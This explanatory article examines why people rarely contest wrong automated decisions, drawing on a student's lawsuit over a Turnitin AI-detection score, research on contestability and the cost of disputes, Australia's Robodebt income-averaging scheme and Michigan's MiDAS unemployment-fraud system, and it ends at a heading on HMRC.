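# When wrong automated decisions stand because disputing them costs too much

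## What it takes to dispute an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision about a person that an organisation bases wholly or mainly on the output of software, such as a score, a match between two databases or a statistical prediction. Benefit agencies use these outputs to look for overpayments, lenders to judge applicants, insurers to approve or refuse treatment, online platforms to remove material, and universities to look for cheating. Some of these decisions are wrong. Organisations usually offer a way to object, and European Union law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. These options can correct an error only if the person affected uses them, and many people have good reasons not to.

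### A student and a score of 100%

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a history course. Newby has autism, and a tutor from the university's support programme had helped him with the essay. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using generative AI. Oelze wrote that Turnitin, a program that many universities use to check student work, had rated the essay 100% AI-generated. Newby denied the charge in writing the same day and added that his parents had tried two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance of AI authorship.

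The university's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, sent Newby a notice of violation and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the ability to register for courses. Oelze was surprised, and told Newby by email that he had expected LaCombe's office to reach its own view, but "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". Newby's appeal went to LaCombe, who rejected it two days later.

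Newby sued, and in January 2026 he won. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the finding on several grounds: Oelze's email undermined the accusation, the university had not let Newby bring an adviser, LaCombe had ignored the results from the other two detectors, and the same official had made the decision and heard the appeal. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector works, so the judgment is of little help to other accused students who want to dispute the score itself. Newby's mother told Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, that the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

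Turnitin's *How to access the AI Writing Report* defines the score as the percentage of qualifying text that was "likely generated by AI". A score of 100% therefore means that the software classed all of that text as likely machine-written. Although the score looks like a probability, the reader can't learn from it how likely it is that AI wrote the text. To signal doubt, Turnitin replaces scores of 1 to 19% with an asterisk, because false positives are more common in that range, but it shows higher scores as plain numbers.

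For disputes, an output counts as *confident* when it carries no usable sign of doubt. A general warning doesn't provide one, because it applies equally to every output. A Turnitin spokeswoman told Newsday that the detector should be one tool among several, but that advice gives a professor no reason to question any particular score.

An output is *arbitrary* when the available evidence does not determine it, so an equally good model, a corrected input or a second run could have given the opposite output. Newby's essay scored 100% on one detector and 0% on two others. If the three detectors are about equally good, the accusation depended on which one the university had bought. Nobody in the case established that they are about equally good, so the conflicting scores suggest that the result was arbitrary but do not prove it.

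An innocent student can do little with that suggestion. Seven Australian education staff who want universities to abandon detectors point out in *Heads we win, tails you lose* (Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2026) that outside a laboratory, nobody can check whether a detector is right, because no independent record exists of who wrote an essay. Several universities ask accused students for drafts and revision histories, but AI agents can now write and revise a document step by step and leave a history that looks like a person's. Bassett and colleagues argue that extra detectors do not help, since they may agree only because they share the same flaws. By the same reasoning, Newby's two scores of 0% could not clear him.

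Bassett and colleagues also show by example why a low error rate does not settle an individual case. Suppose that a detector flags 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and that students submit 1,000 papers. The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written then depends on how many of the 1,000 are:

| AI-written papers among 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flagged paper is AI-written |
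|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9 | 90.9% |
| 300 | 270 | 7 | 97.5% |

They conclude that, since no university knows which row it is in, detector scores can never show that misconduct is more likely than not, even combined with other common indicators. That conclusion is stronger than the arithmetic supports. A university with good reason to think that a tenth of its students hand in AI-written work could treat a flag as fairly strong evidence, if the 1% rate holds for current students. (Turnitin tested its detector on papers from before 2019, when students had read no AI-written prose.) But even in the last row, seven students did nothing wrong, and they have no better way to show it than anyone else.

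### Contestation and recourse

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways to respond to an adverse decision, recourse and contestation. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and changing one's circumstances to get a better one next time, as when a rejected borrower pays off a debt and applies again. Contestation means arguing that the decision is wrong and that the organisation should reverse it. Researchers have built many tools for recourse and few for contestation, partly because organisations have little incentive to give people evidence against their own decisions. Recourse is of no use to someone like Newby, who said he had not cheated, because the workshop could only teach him to avoid cheating.

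Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways a decision can be wrong. When an organisation cannot observe a fact, such as whether a student cheated, it estimates a probability from the features it can measure and acts if the estimate passes a threshold. The decision is *normatively* incorrect if it does not match the fact. It is *epistemically* incorrect if the true probability, given those features, falls on the other side of the threshold from the estimate. An honest student whose prose closely resembles machine text may face a decision that is epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. Attacking the model would not help this student, who needs evidence from outside it, such as handwritten notes.

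Besides such outside evidence, they name two grounds on which an organisation should reverse its decision. One is an error in the person's data that changes the result once corrected. The other is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally accurate models that disagree about the same person. They do not include explanations of how a model reached its output, and they prove that popular explanation methods can at most show that the model errs somewhere near a case, not whether it erred in the case itself. Their account assumes that both sides want the right answer, and it leaves open who would supply the evidence if the organisation were unwilling to.

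### Naming, blaming and claiming

Most wrongs never reach the stage at which evidence matters. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into three steps. *Naming* is recognising that one has been harmed. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation expected to have trouble breathing after ten years, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem. *Blaming* turns the injury into a grievance against someone, here the employer or the manufacturer. *Claiming* is taking the grievance to that party and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins when that party rejects the claim, and a long delay can amount to a rejection.

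Felstiner and colleagues argued that most people drop out at the early steps. They concluded that cheaper courts and free lawyers may mostly benefit people who have already got as far as a dispute, and so widen the gap between them and everyone else.

Each step is harder when the decision is automated. A person must first learn that a decision was made and then see it as wrong, which is difficult when a precise score from an official system looks like a finding of fact. Blaming someone is hard when several people and a piece of software share the work. According to LaCombe's notice, Oelze had found Newby responsible, but Oelze believed that the finding was up to LaCombe's office. Newby had a named professor to answer and parents who knew how to test the essay themselves, and he made his claim within hours of the report. Few people in later cases had these advantages.

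### Standing, evidence and willingness

Three barriers remain for a person who knows what happened and whom to hold responsible.

Standing is the recognised right to bring a challenge before a court or other reviewer. Newby had it in a narrow form, because New York courts that review discipline at private universities ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. If Adelphi had followed its rules more carefully and Oelze had not sent his email, a student with the same essay and score might well have lost.

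Evidence is a barrier because the organisation usually holds the data and the software. The burden of proof also tends to shift to the person disputing the decision, who then loses if evidence is missing. In misconduct cases, universities are formally required to prove their accusations. But Bassett and colleagues report that accused students feel they must prove their innocence, and cite one American college that makes students responsible for proving that their work is original.

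Willingness is whether a person with a right and some evidence will think a dispute worth the trouble. Simple expected-value arithmetic captures much of it. Let *p* be the chance of winning, *B* the amount at stake, *C* the cost of the dispute, which the person pays whatever the result, and *L* the extra loss on defeat, such as a penalty or the other side's fees. A person gains by contesting only if

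pB > C + (1 − p)L

If a wrong decision costs someone 600 and they have a 60% chance of overturning it, a dispute recovers 0.6 × 600 = 360 on average. If the dispute costs 300 and losing adds another 200, the expected cost is 300 + 0.4 × 200 = 380. The person would probably win, but does better to give up because disputing loses them 20 on average. With these stakes, the chance of winning must exceed 62.5% for a dispute to be worthwhile. If the cost of disputing rises to 600, even a person certain to win gains nothing.

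Small changes in the terms reverse the result. If losing carried no penalty, the right side would fall to 300 and the same person would contest. An internal appeal that requires little more than time can also make contesting worthwhile. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports on a Texas student who received an F over alleged AI use and got the decision reversed on appeal.

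The formula treats a certain loss of 300 as equivalent to a gamble with the same average, but someone without 300 to spend cannot take the gamble. *C* should also include distress. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey of students who had been through an investigation, though there were only 22 of them. The stake can also be larger than the immediate penalty. Newby's penalty was a workshop, but a second finding could have led to suspension or expulsion, and his mother said that this risk left the family no choice but to sue. A family that could not afford to sue would have had to live with the same risk.

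### Why people do not appeal

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people respond to adverse decisions in two places. Near Chennai, India, families from the Irula, a historically marginalised tribal community, were applying for the land deeds they needed before they could build a house. In two cities in the Boston area, people were applying for public housing and rent vouchers or trying to keep them. The researchers interviewed 44 people, including applicants, officials, lawyers and charity workers, according to *Contestability on the Margins*, a summary from Harvard CRCS, the research centre behind the project. None of the offices used algorithms. The researchers wanted to know what already stops people from contesting decisions, before agencies automate them.

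Some housing applicants in the Boston area never got as far as disputing a decision. They generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, and those who missed a letter could lose their place on a waiting list that took years to clear. One woman who had checked on her application regularly for about a decade found that her name was no longer on the list and that she would have to reapply. Staff sent letters by certified mail, but few applicants replied to warnings of a possible denial, and one official wondered whether the letters had arrived.

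Other people knew about the decision and were afraid to object. An immigrant from El Salvador was refused priority status, appealed with the help of a case manager and won. She still could not say why the authority had refused her, and told the researchers she would not appeal again because "I don't wanna bother anybody". In one Indian village, residents said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. In the formula, this counts as a large *L*, even though no official rule mentions it.

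The Irula families kept contesting, mostly in groups, through joint letters and sit-ins. Individuals who succeeded usually had help from an intermediary. Case managers and charity workers took over much of the travel and paperwork, and lawyers raised the chance of winning by describing a client's circumstances in terms that an official would accept. For example, a tenant alone at a hearing might only apologise and promise that it would not happen again, while a lawyer would bring a treatment plan. Karusala and colleagues concluded that an explanation and a human reviewer, the two safeguards policymakers most often propose, were not enough by themselves.

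The researchers found many of their interviewees through lawyers, case managers and a charity, so people who never found help are probably underrepresented. A study of this kind also cannot measure what share of people give up. The study's relevance to automated systems is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because a missed letter or a fear of retaliation hinders a dispute in the same way however the agency reached its decision.

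### What an error costs the institution

An error costs the organisation nothing until somebody disputes it. Suppose an agency wrongly takes 600 from each of 1,000 people, on the terms of the earlier example. Most of them are better off giving up. If 20 contest anyway and 12 win, the agency repays 7,200 and keeps 592,800. It also learns of only 12 errors, so its own records make the system look accurate. The agency often sets the deadline, the form and the default rule, which determines the outcome when one side does not reply. Every added difficulty reduces the number of errors the agency has to repay, whether or not it intends this.

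A university makes no money from a false accusation, but the burden still falls mainly on the student. Bergin (2025) reported that Australian Catholic University had accused about 6,000 students of misconduct in a year, most often for using AI. WDEF's *University Wrongly Accused Students Of AI Cheating Using Flawed AI Detection Software* reports that a deputy vice-chancellor called the figures "substantially overstated" and said that investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. Investigations could last six months. One nursing student's transcript read "results withheld" while she was looking for her first job, a harm she would have suffered even if the university had cleared her. The dismissal rate does not measure how many of the remaining students were innocent but chose not to fight.

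Organisations do face some pressure to get decisions right. Adelphi publicly lost a lawsuit, and Newby's lawyer told Newsday that many parents had since contacted him about similar accusations. But that pressure existed only because one family could pay for the lawsuit. The OIA's *Casework note*, from the body that reviews student complaints in England and Wales, reports that complaints about AI and misconduct remain few. Universities may rarely get these cases wrong, or few of the students they wrong may get as far as a complaint.

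## Australia's Robodebt and the debts people had to disprove

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, compared tax records with the earnings recipients had declared. If the two differed, recipients had to explain why or face a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated how the scheme began and why it lasted so long. In the inquiry's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

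### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing for two weeks is due the full payment for those weeks, even if they earned well earlier in the year. But the tax office knew only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole tax year. The department closed this gap with *income averaging*, which treats earnings as if they had arrived in equal amounts every fortnight. The calculation went as follows:

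1. The department obtained the total that an employer had reported to the tax office.
2. Software compared this total with the person's declared earnings, and the department asked the person to explain any difference.
3. If the person did not reply, gave an explanation that the department rejected, or confirmed the total, the software spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period.
4. For each fortnight on benefit, the software worked out what the person would have been due on the averaged income.
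5. The department demanded the difference between that amount and what it had paid, and could add a 10% penalty.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 on benefit, correctly declaring zero earnings each time. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
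|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Declared to Centrelink | Not on benefit | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Apparently undeclared | None | A$1,000 |

Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no earnings, the person was due the A$550 they received, so they owe nothing. On averaged earnings of A$1,000, they would have been due only 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$100. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, and the penalty raises the bill to A$6,435.

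Everyone in this example, including the employer, reported the truth. The mistake was to infer fortnightly earnings from a yearly total. The same A$26,000 would fit someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, hid it while on benefit, and did owe the A$5,850. Both people would have the same total on their tax record, so the debt calculated from it was arbitrary.

Averaging is accurate for someone with steady pay, and the law allowed it in limited circumstances. Before Robodebt, officials used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement. It works badly for casual workers, and for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide (Austaxpolicy). The department had evidence of the problem before Robodebt started. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's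 Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, so this does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

### What the government hoped to gain

The government that took office in 2013 had promised to control spending and reduce debt. Officials comparing records had found 866,857 possible overpayments over three tax years, but staff reviewed only about 20,000 files a year by hand. Automation offered a way to deal with the rest at little cost. Ministers also presented it as fairness to taxpayers. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister in December 2014, planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". In the 2015 budget, the government expected a package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme.

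People with irregular earnings found it hard to declare them correctly, and some had been overpaid. But the Commission heard evidence that there was very little fraud, and staff had already been choosing the files with the largest discrepancies for review. Those 20,000 files a year had probably yielded most of the recoverable money.

The government eventually budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion between 2014–15 and 2021–22. The Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, suspend and wind back, a net loss of A$565 million. The online system worked so poorly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

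The government also had early warning that the scheme might be unlawful. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told Morrison that the plan would need new legislation. The version that went to Cabinet a month later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

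### How the burden of proof moved

Under the old process, the department had to find evidence of a debt before it could claim one. When the two records differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the difference remained, used legal powers to make the employer provide detailed pay records.

Robodebt shifted the work of finding evidence from the department to recipients, although the department kept its power to demand records from employers. The first reviews went back to the 2010–11 tax year, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Some recipients did not want to contact a former employer they had fallen out with, or to reveal that they had been on benefits.

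The department also made it harder to reply. It left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website, which sometimes failed. It wrote to former recipients at old addresses or through online accounts they no longer checked, and counted their failure to reply against them. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than assumed in the budget, but the department went ahead with the scheme. By late January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

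Replying could also lead to a debt. Some people logged on and confirmed the income total their employer had reported because it was correct for the year. Nobody had warned them that the department would then spread it over fortnights when they had not worked. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so even people who suspected a mistake could not easily find it.

The department defended the scheme by saying that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because people who did not reply could be given a debt whether they owed one or not. In 2017 the department required staff to take a manual step before averaging and, for several months, suspended averaging for many people who had not completed a review. After these changes, about 48% of people who received a letter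 had no debt raised against them. This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier 20%, since it may include unfinished reviews, but the increase suggests that many of the earlier debts resulted from the practice of raising debts against people who did not reply.

All this raised the cost of a dispute (*C* in the expected-value formula) and lowered the chance of winning it (*p*). People who complained publicly risked a further loss (*L*). In early 2017 Alan Tudge, then human services minister, used information about individual recipients in the media to counter criticism, which the Commission called an abuse of power. Some people paid money they did not owe because they could not find the evidence or could not face the process.

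### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

People who contested a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) describes the tribunal's two tiers of review. At the first, members heard cases in private, with only the recipient present, and the tribunal did not publish their decisions. Either side could then ask the second tier for a fresh review, and the tribunal usually published those decisions.

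In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the first tier, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and that the method was unlawful. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend, and its written reply did not answer two of them. The department later decided it had no grounds to appeal. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read the decision.

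Carney ruled the same way four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Other members agreed with him, and between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions that rejected or questioned debts because they relied on averaging, compared with about 114 that accepted averaging. The Commission found that the decisions accepting averaging, unlike Carney's, had not considered the relevant law. Some of the 431 came after the scheme ended, so officials did not have all of them as warnings while it was running.

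After each loss, the department complied with the tribunal's ruling in that person's case but kept averaging other people's income. It didn't tell later applicants or the tribunal about the earlier rulings, and it justified continuing by pointing out that not every tribunal member had rejected the method. Nobody passed the tribunal's decisions on to the head of the Department of Social Services, who by law had to take them into account.

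Accepting one of these defeats lost the department a single debt, while an appeal could have produced a published ruling that threatened all of them. The roughly A$2.5 billion that the government refunded or wrote off in 2020 gives an idea of how much was at risk. At least one official spelled out this reasoning, recommending in May 2018 against challenging a ruling because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme.

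A published ruling would have shown later recipients that the method itself was unlawful, and they could have cited it instead of hunting for old payslips. Without one, each person had to work out the flaw for themselves, and few did. The 545 decisions on averaging amount to about one for every 700 people who later received refunds.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017, but this check failed too. The Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice from him, then supplied it with a false explanation of why the advice no longer applied. He reported in April that the system produced accurate debts from the available information, and he did not question whether averaging was legal. Ministers then cited his report as proof that averaging was legal.

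In 2018 the Department of Social Services asked a law firm for advice, prompted by an article by Carney, who had by then left the tribunal, and another ruling against averaging. In August the firm delivered a draft advising that the law did not permit averaging. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version or acted on the draft, and the scheme continued for more than a year.

### Debts cancelled before a court could rule

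A court was harder to ignore because its judgments are public and it could declare income averaging unlawful. In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. Government lawyers advised in March that she had good prospects, since her earnings had varied and no law allowed officials to assume they were steady. The department recalculated her debt from other evidence and reduced it to zero, hoping the case would end, instead of defending averaging in court and getting a ruling.

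This tactic works because a court generally needs a live dispute to decide, and once the debt is gone, the person has little left to argue about. Masterton may not have been the first. Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice* reproduces a parliamentary answer in which a speaker for the later Labor government claimed that officials had cut debts to zero on 76 other occasions when people went to court. Labor had strong political reasons to criticise its predecessor, and the answer does not show why officials changed each debt.

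Deanna Amato filed a similar case in June 2019, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling. But by then the department had asked the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, about averaging. In September he advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had declared. Another lawyer advised that the government had no properly arguable defence against Amato.

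The government settled her case in November 2019, but this time the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became formal, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, represented both women and could keep challenging the use of averaging in a second case after the government ended the first. Few individuals could afford to do the same.

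Officials defended averaging throughout as a last resort, based on the best evidence available when a recipient supplied nothing better. An agency needs some way to proceed when people do not reply, but the best evidence available may still be too weak to prove a debt, and the department could have demanded better evidence from employers.

### Refunds and compensation

Recipients began a class action on the day of the November announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim for repayment. The government then agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel another A$1.751 billion in unpaid debts.

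The government settled the rest of the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. Murphy (2021) approved the terms in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government paid A$112 million, which covered interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The settlement did little for people who had gone without food, fallen into other debts or suffered severe distress. The Commission later heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the government pursued them under the scheme.

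The Commission's findings led the recipients' lawyers to appeal the original settlement in September 2024. That settlement had taken no account of evidence that ministers and officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to it. The government agreed to a new settlement, which Beach (2026) approved on 23 June 2026 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

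People again had to act to receive compensation, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave them until 6 March 2026 to register or lose any right to it. Only about a third as many people registered as had received refunds in 2020. Some of those who didn't register may have had no claim under the new terms, but anyone with a claim who overlooked the notice got nothing.

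In August, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company financing the lawsuit had appealed over its share of the payout. The government also proposed a law to exempt compensation from tax and benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed it in September, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026).

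### Investigations and law reform

The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal investigative agency. The agency's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

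The most direct reform concerns the tribunal. In October 2024 a new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one. Kyrou describes several powers and duties that address what went wrong:

- The tribunal must publish any decision that its president considers legally significant or important for policy.
- The president can send a case that raises a general problem to a senior panel, whose decisions other members must normally consider in similar cases.
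- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
- The president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies and a revived oversight council, which can investigate them.

Kyrou argues that with these rules the tribunal would probably have confronted Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney first ruled. He concedes that an agency could still avoid a panel decision by settling on terms that suit the applicant. The president could then alert ministers and the council, so a settlement would no longer be enough to hide the issue. This improves on the position Masterton faced, but it depends on the president recognising the pattern and choosing to act, and it still requires somebody to bring a case.

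Reform of the wider rules on automation has been slower. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations, and publication of the underlying rules so that independent experts could check them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle. In March 2026 the MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a legislated framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

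The Commission also recommended restoring a six-year limit on recovering old debts, which would reduce the need for old payslips. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* lists that limit among the recommendations the government has not carried out. The party, a critic of the government, adds that ministers introduced legislation to retrospectively legalise the collection of more than A$4 billion in other welfare debts. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, judges that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help with systemic harm, though that is untested. He argues that they do little about the structural causes that make such schemes likely.

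## Michigan and Britain, where no reply counted against the claimant

Robodebt raised many of its debts against people who had not answered a letter. Agencies in Michigan and Britain also treated silence as a reason to decide against someone. Michigan used software to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, and later re-examined cases that nobody had appealed. In Britain, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants in 2025 because travel records suggested they had left the country. It ended the claims of people who did not reply.

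### How a mismatch became fraud

The 2008 financial crisis pushed Michigan's unemployment rate to 15.3%, and by 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors also thought the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency hired three companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, under a contract worth more than $47 million. It also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

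The agency never published the details of how MiDAS worked, but Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs the process from court documents and interviews with lawyers:

1. MiDAS searched up to six years of claimants' and employers' records and flagged apparent mismatches.
2. It sent a questionnaire to the person's account on the benefits website and allowed ten days for a reply.
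3. It then sent a letter accusing the person of fraud and demanding repayment, with 30 days to appeal.
4. After those 30 days, the state began taking money from the person's wages and tax refunds.

Some of the mismatches came from averaging, as in Australia. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February and claiming benefits. The agency divided this sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and concluded that he had earned $723.62 each week, including the weeks when he was out of work.

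Other accusations began with a disagreement about why a job had ended. MiDAS treated the employer's account as true and the worker's as a lie. Carmelita Colvin, a cleaner near Detroit, believed her employer had suspended her and then let her go, but the employer reported she had quit. In 2014 the agency told her she had committed fraud and owed more than $13,000. At a hearing years later, the employer admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

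The agency demanded the benefits back with interest, plus a fine of four times their value. For an alleged overpayment of $2,000, the bill was $10,000 before interest. With that much at stake, disputing even a fairly weak case would be worthwhile under the expected-value formula, but many people did not know there was anything to dispute. Most claimants checked their online account only while receiving benefits, and many had moved by the time the agency sent its letter.

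Brian Russell, an electrician, found out that Michigan was claiming money from him when it took $11,000 from his 2015 tax refund. At an agency office, he learned that he was being charged $22,000. He called the agency repeatedly. In one month of 2014, it had left about 90% of more than 260,000 calls unanswered. When he finally reached someone, they told him that he had missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

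A University of Michigan law clinic took Russell's case to a judge, who dismissed the charge, and the agency refunded most of the money. By then Russell had declared bankruptcy, gone without some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement. Few people had such help, because Michigan did not give people accused of unemployment fraud a right to free legal representation until 2017. Steve Gray, who ran the clinic, warned federal officials that the forms were so confusing that some innocent people incriminated themselves by replying.

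### Reviewing the cases nobody appealed

An overturn rate normally covers only decisions that somebody challenged. It is a poor guide to the rest, because people with strong evidence or a lawyer are more likely to appeal. Michigan provides rare evidence about the unchallenged decisions because the state went back and checked them.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, and in 2016 Congressman Sander Levin pressed it to review the old ones. It reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 findings in the first batch, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes its progress on the next group, about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part.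 WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* reports the final result, which covers people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed.

| Findings reviewed | Number reviewed | Number reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, fully automated | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, up to May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Final total, none appealed | Over 62,000 | About 44,000 | About 70% |

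The final total has a reversal rate below 93% because it combines automated findings with those that staff had handled. Some accounts give a rate of 85% for the automated findings, and Undark puts the error rate with human involvement at 44%. If about 41,000 findings were automated and 21,000 involved staff, the expected number of reversals is 0.85 × 41,000 + 0.44 × 21,000, or about 44,000, which is compatible with the final total. The 93% would then apply only to the first batch, and the agency would have reversed about three-quarters of the remaining automated findings. The split between 41,000 and 21,000 is an inference, and the agency must have added or reclassified cases later, since in May 2017 it was still counting only about 50,000 in all.

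Staff involvement seems to have roughly halved the error rate, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Nearly half of the findings that involved staff were still wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals in this group to averaged quarterly wages. Staff who accepted the averaged figure would have repeated the software's mistake.

The reversal rate measures how many fraud accusations the agency could not support, not how many claimants were innocent. The US Department of Labor had ruled out averaging as evidence of fraud, so the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied week-by-week wages, and many employers would not. Missing records, which had previously counted against the claimant, now counted against the agency, although nobody knew any more about what the person had earned. It is reasonable to judge fraud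 accusations by whether the agency could support them, because fraud requires intent as well as an overpayment.

Other reversals show more directly why silence was poor evidence. In 15% of them, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, the agency had relevant information on file that had arrived after the decision. Together, these cases involved about 1,500 people whose answers might have prevented a fraud finding if the agency had reached them sooner or waited longer.

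### Refunds and the Bauserman case

The state refunded $20.8 million after the reviews. Often it had not yet collected the penalty, so it had nothing to return. Among the reversals involving staff up to May 2017, only 13% led to a refund, which averaged about $800. An uncollected debt could still harm a person. In 2017 a county sheriff's office turned Colvin down for a job because of the fraud finding and the money she supposedly owed. A judge dismissed her case in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation.

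Two class actions sought changes and compensation. The first, in federal court, ended with a settlement in early 2017. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the settlement. The agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, to obtain wage records that could be matched to particular weeks, and to delay collection while an appeal was pending. Each measure addressed a step at which MiDAS had turned missing information into a debt. Legislators also reduced the fines and improved the notices that year.

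In the other case, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the plaintiffs sought damages for harm that a refund did not cover. People had lost homes and cars, and more than a thousand had filed for bankruptcy. The case began in 2015, and Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. According to Carr, it covered about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any fees. Roughly 40,000 people had been accused, although many of them had never had money taken.

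The findings that the agency had upheld remained in dispute after the reviews. In March 2020, the new director of the university's law clinic told state senators that the agency was still pursuing close to 20,000 people whom MiDAS had accused.

### HMRC and the flights that nobody took

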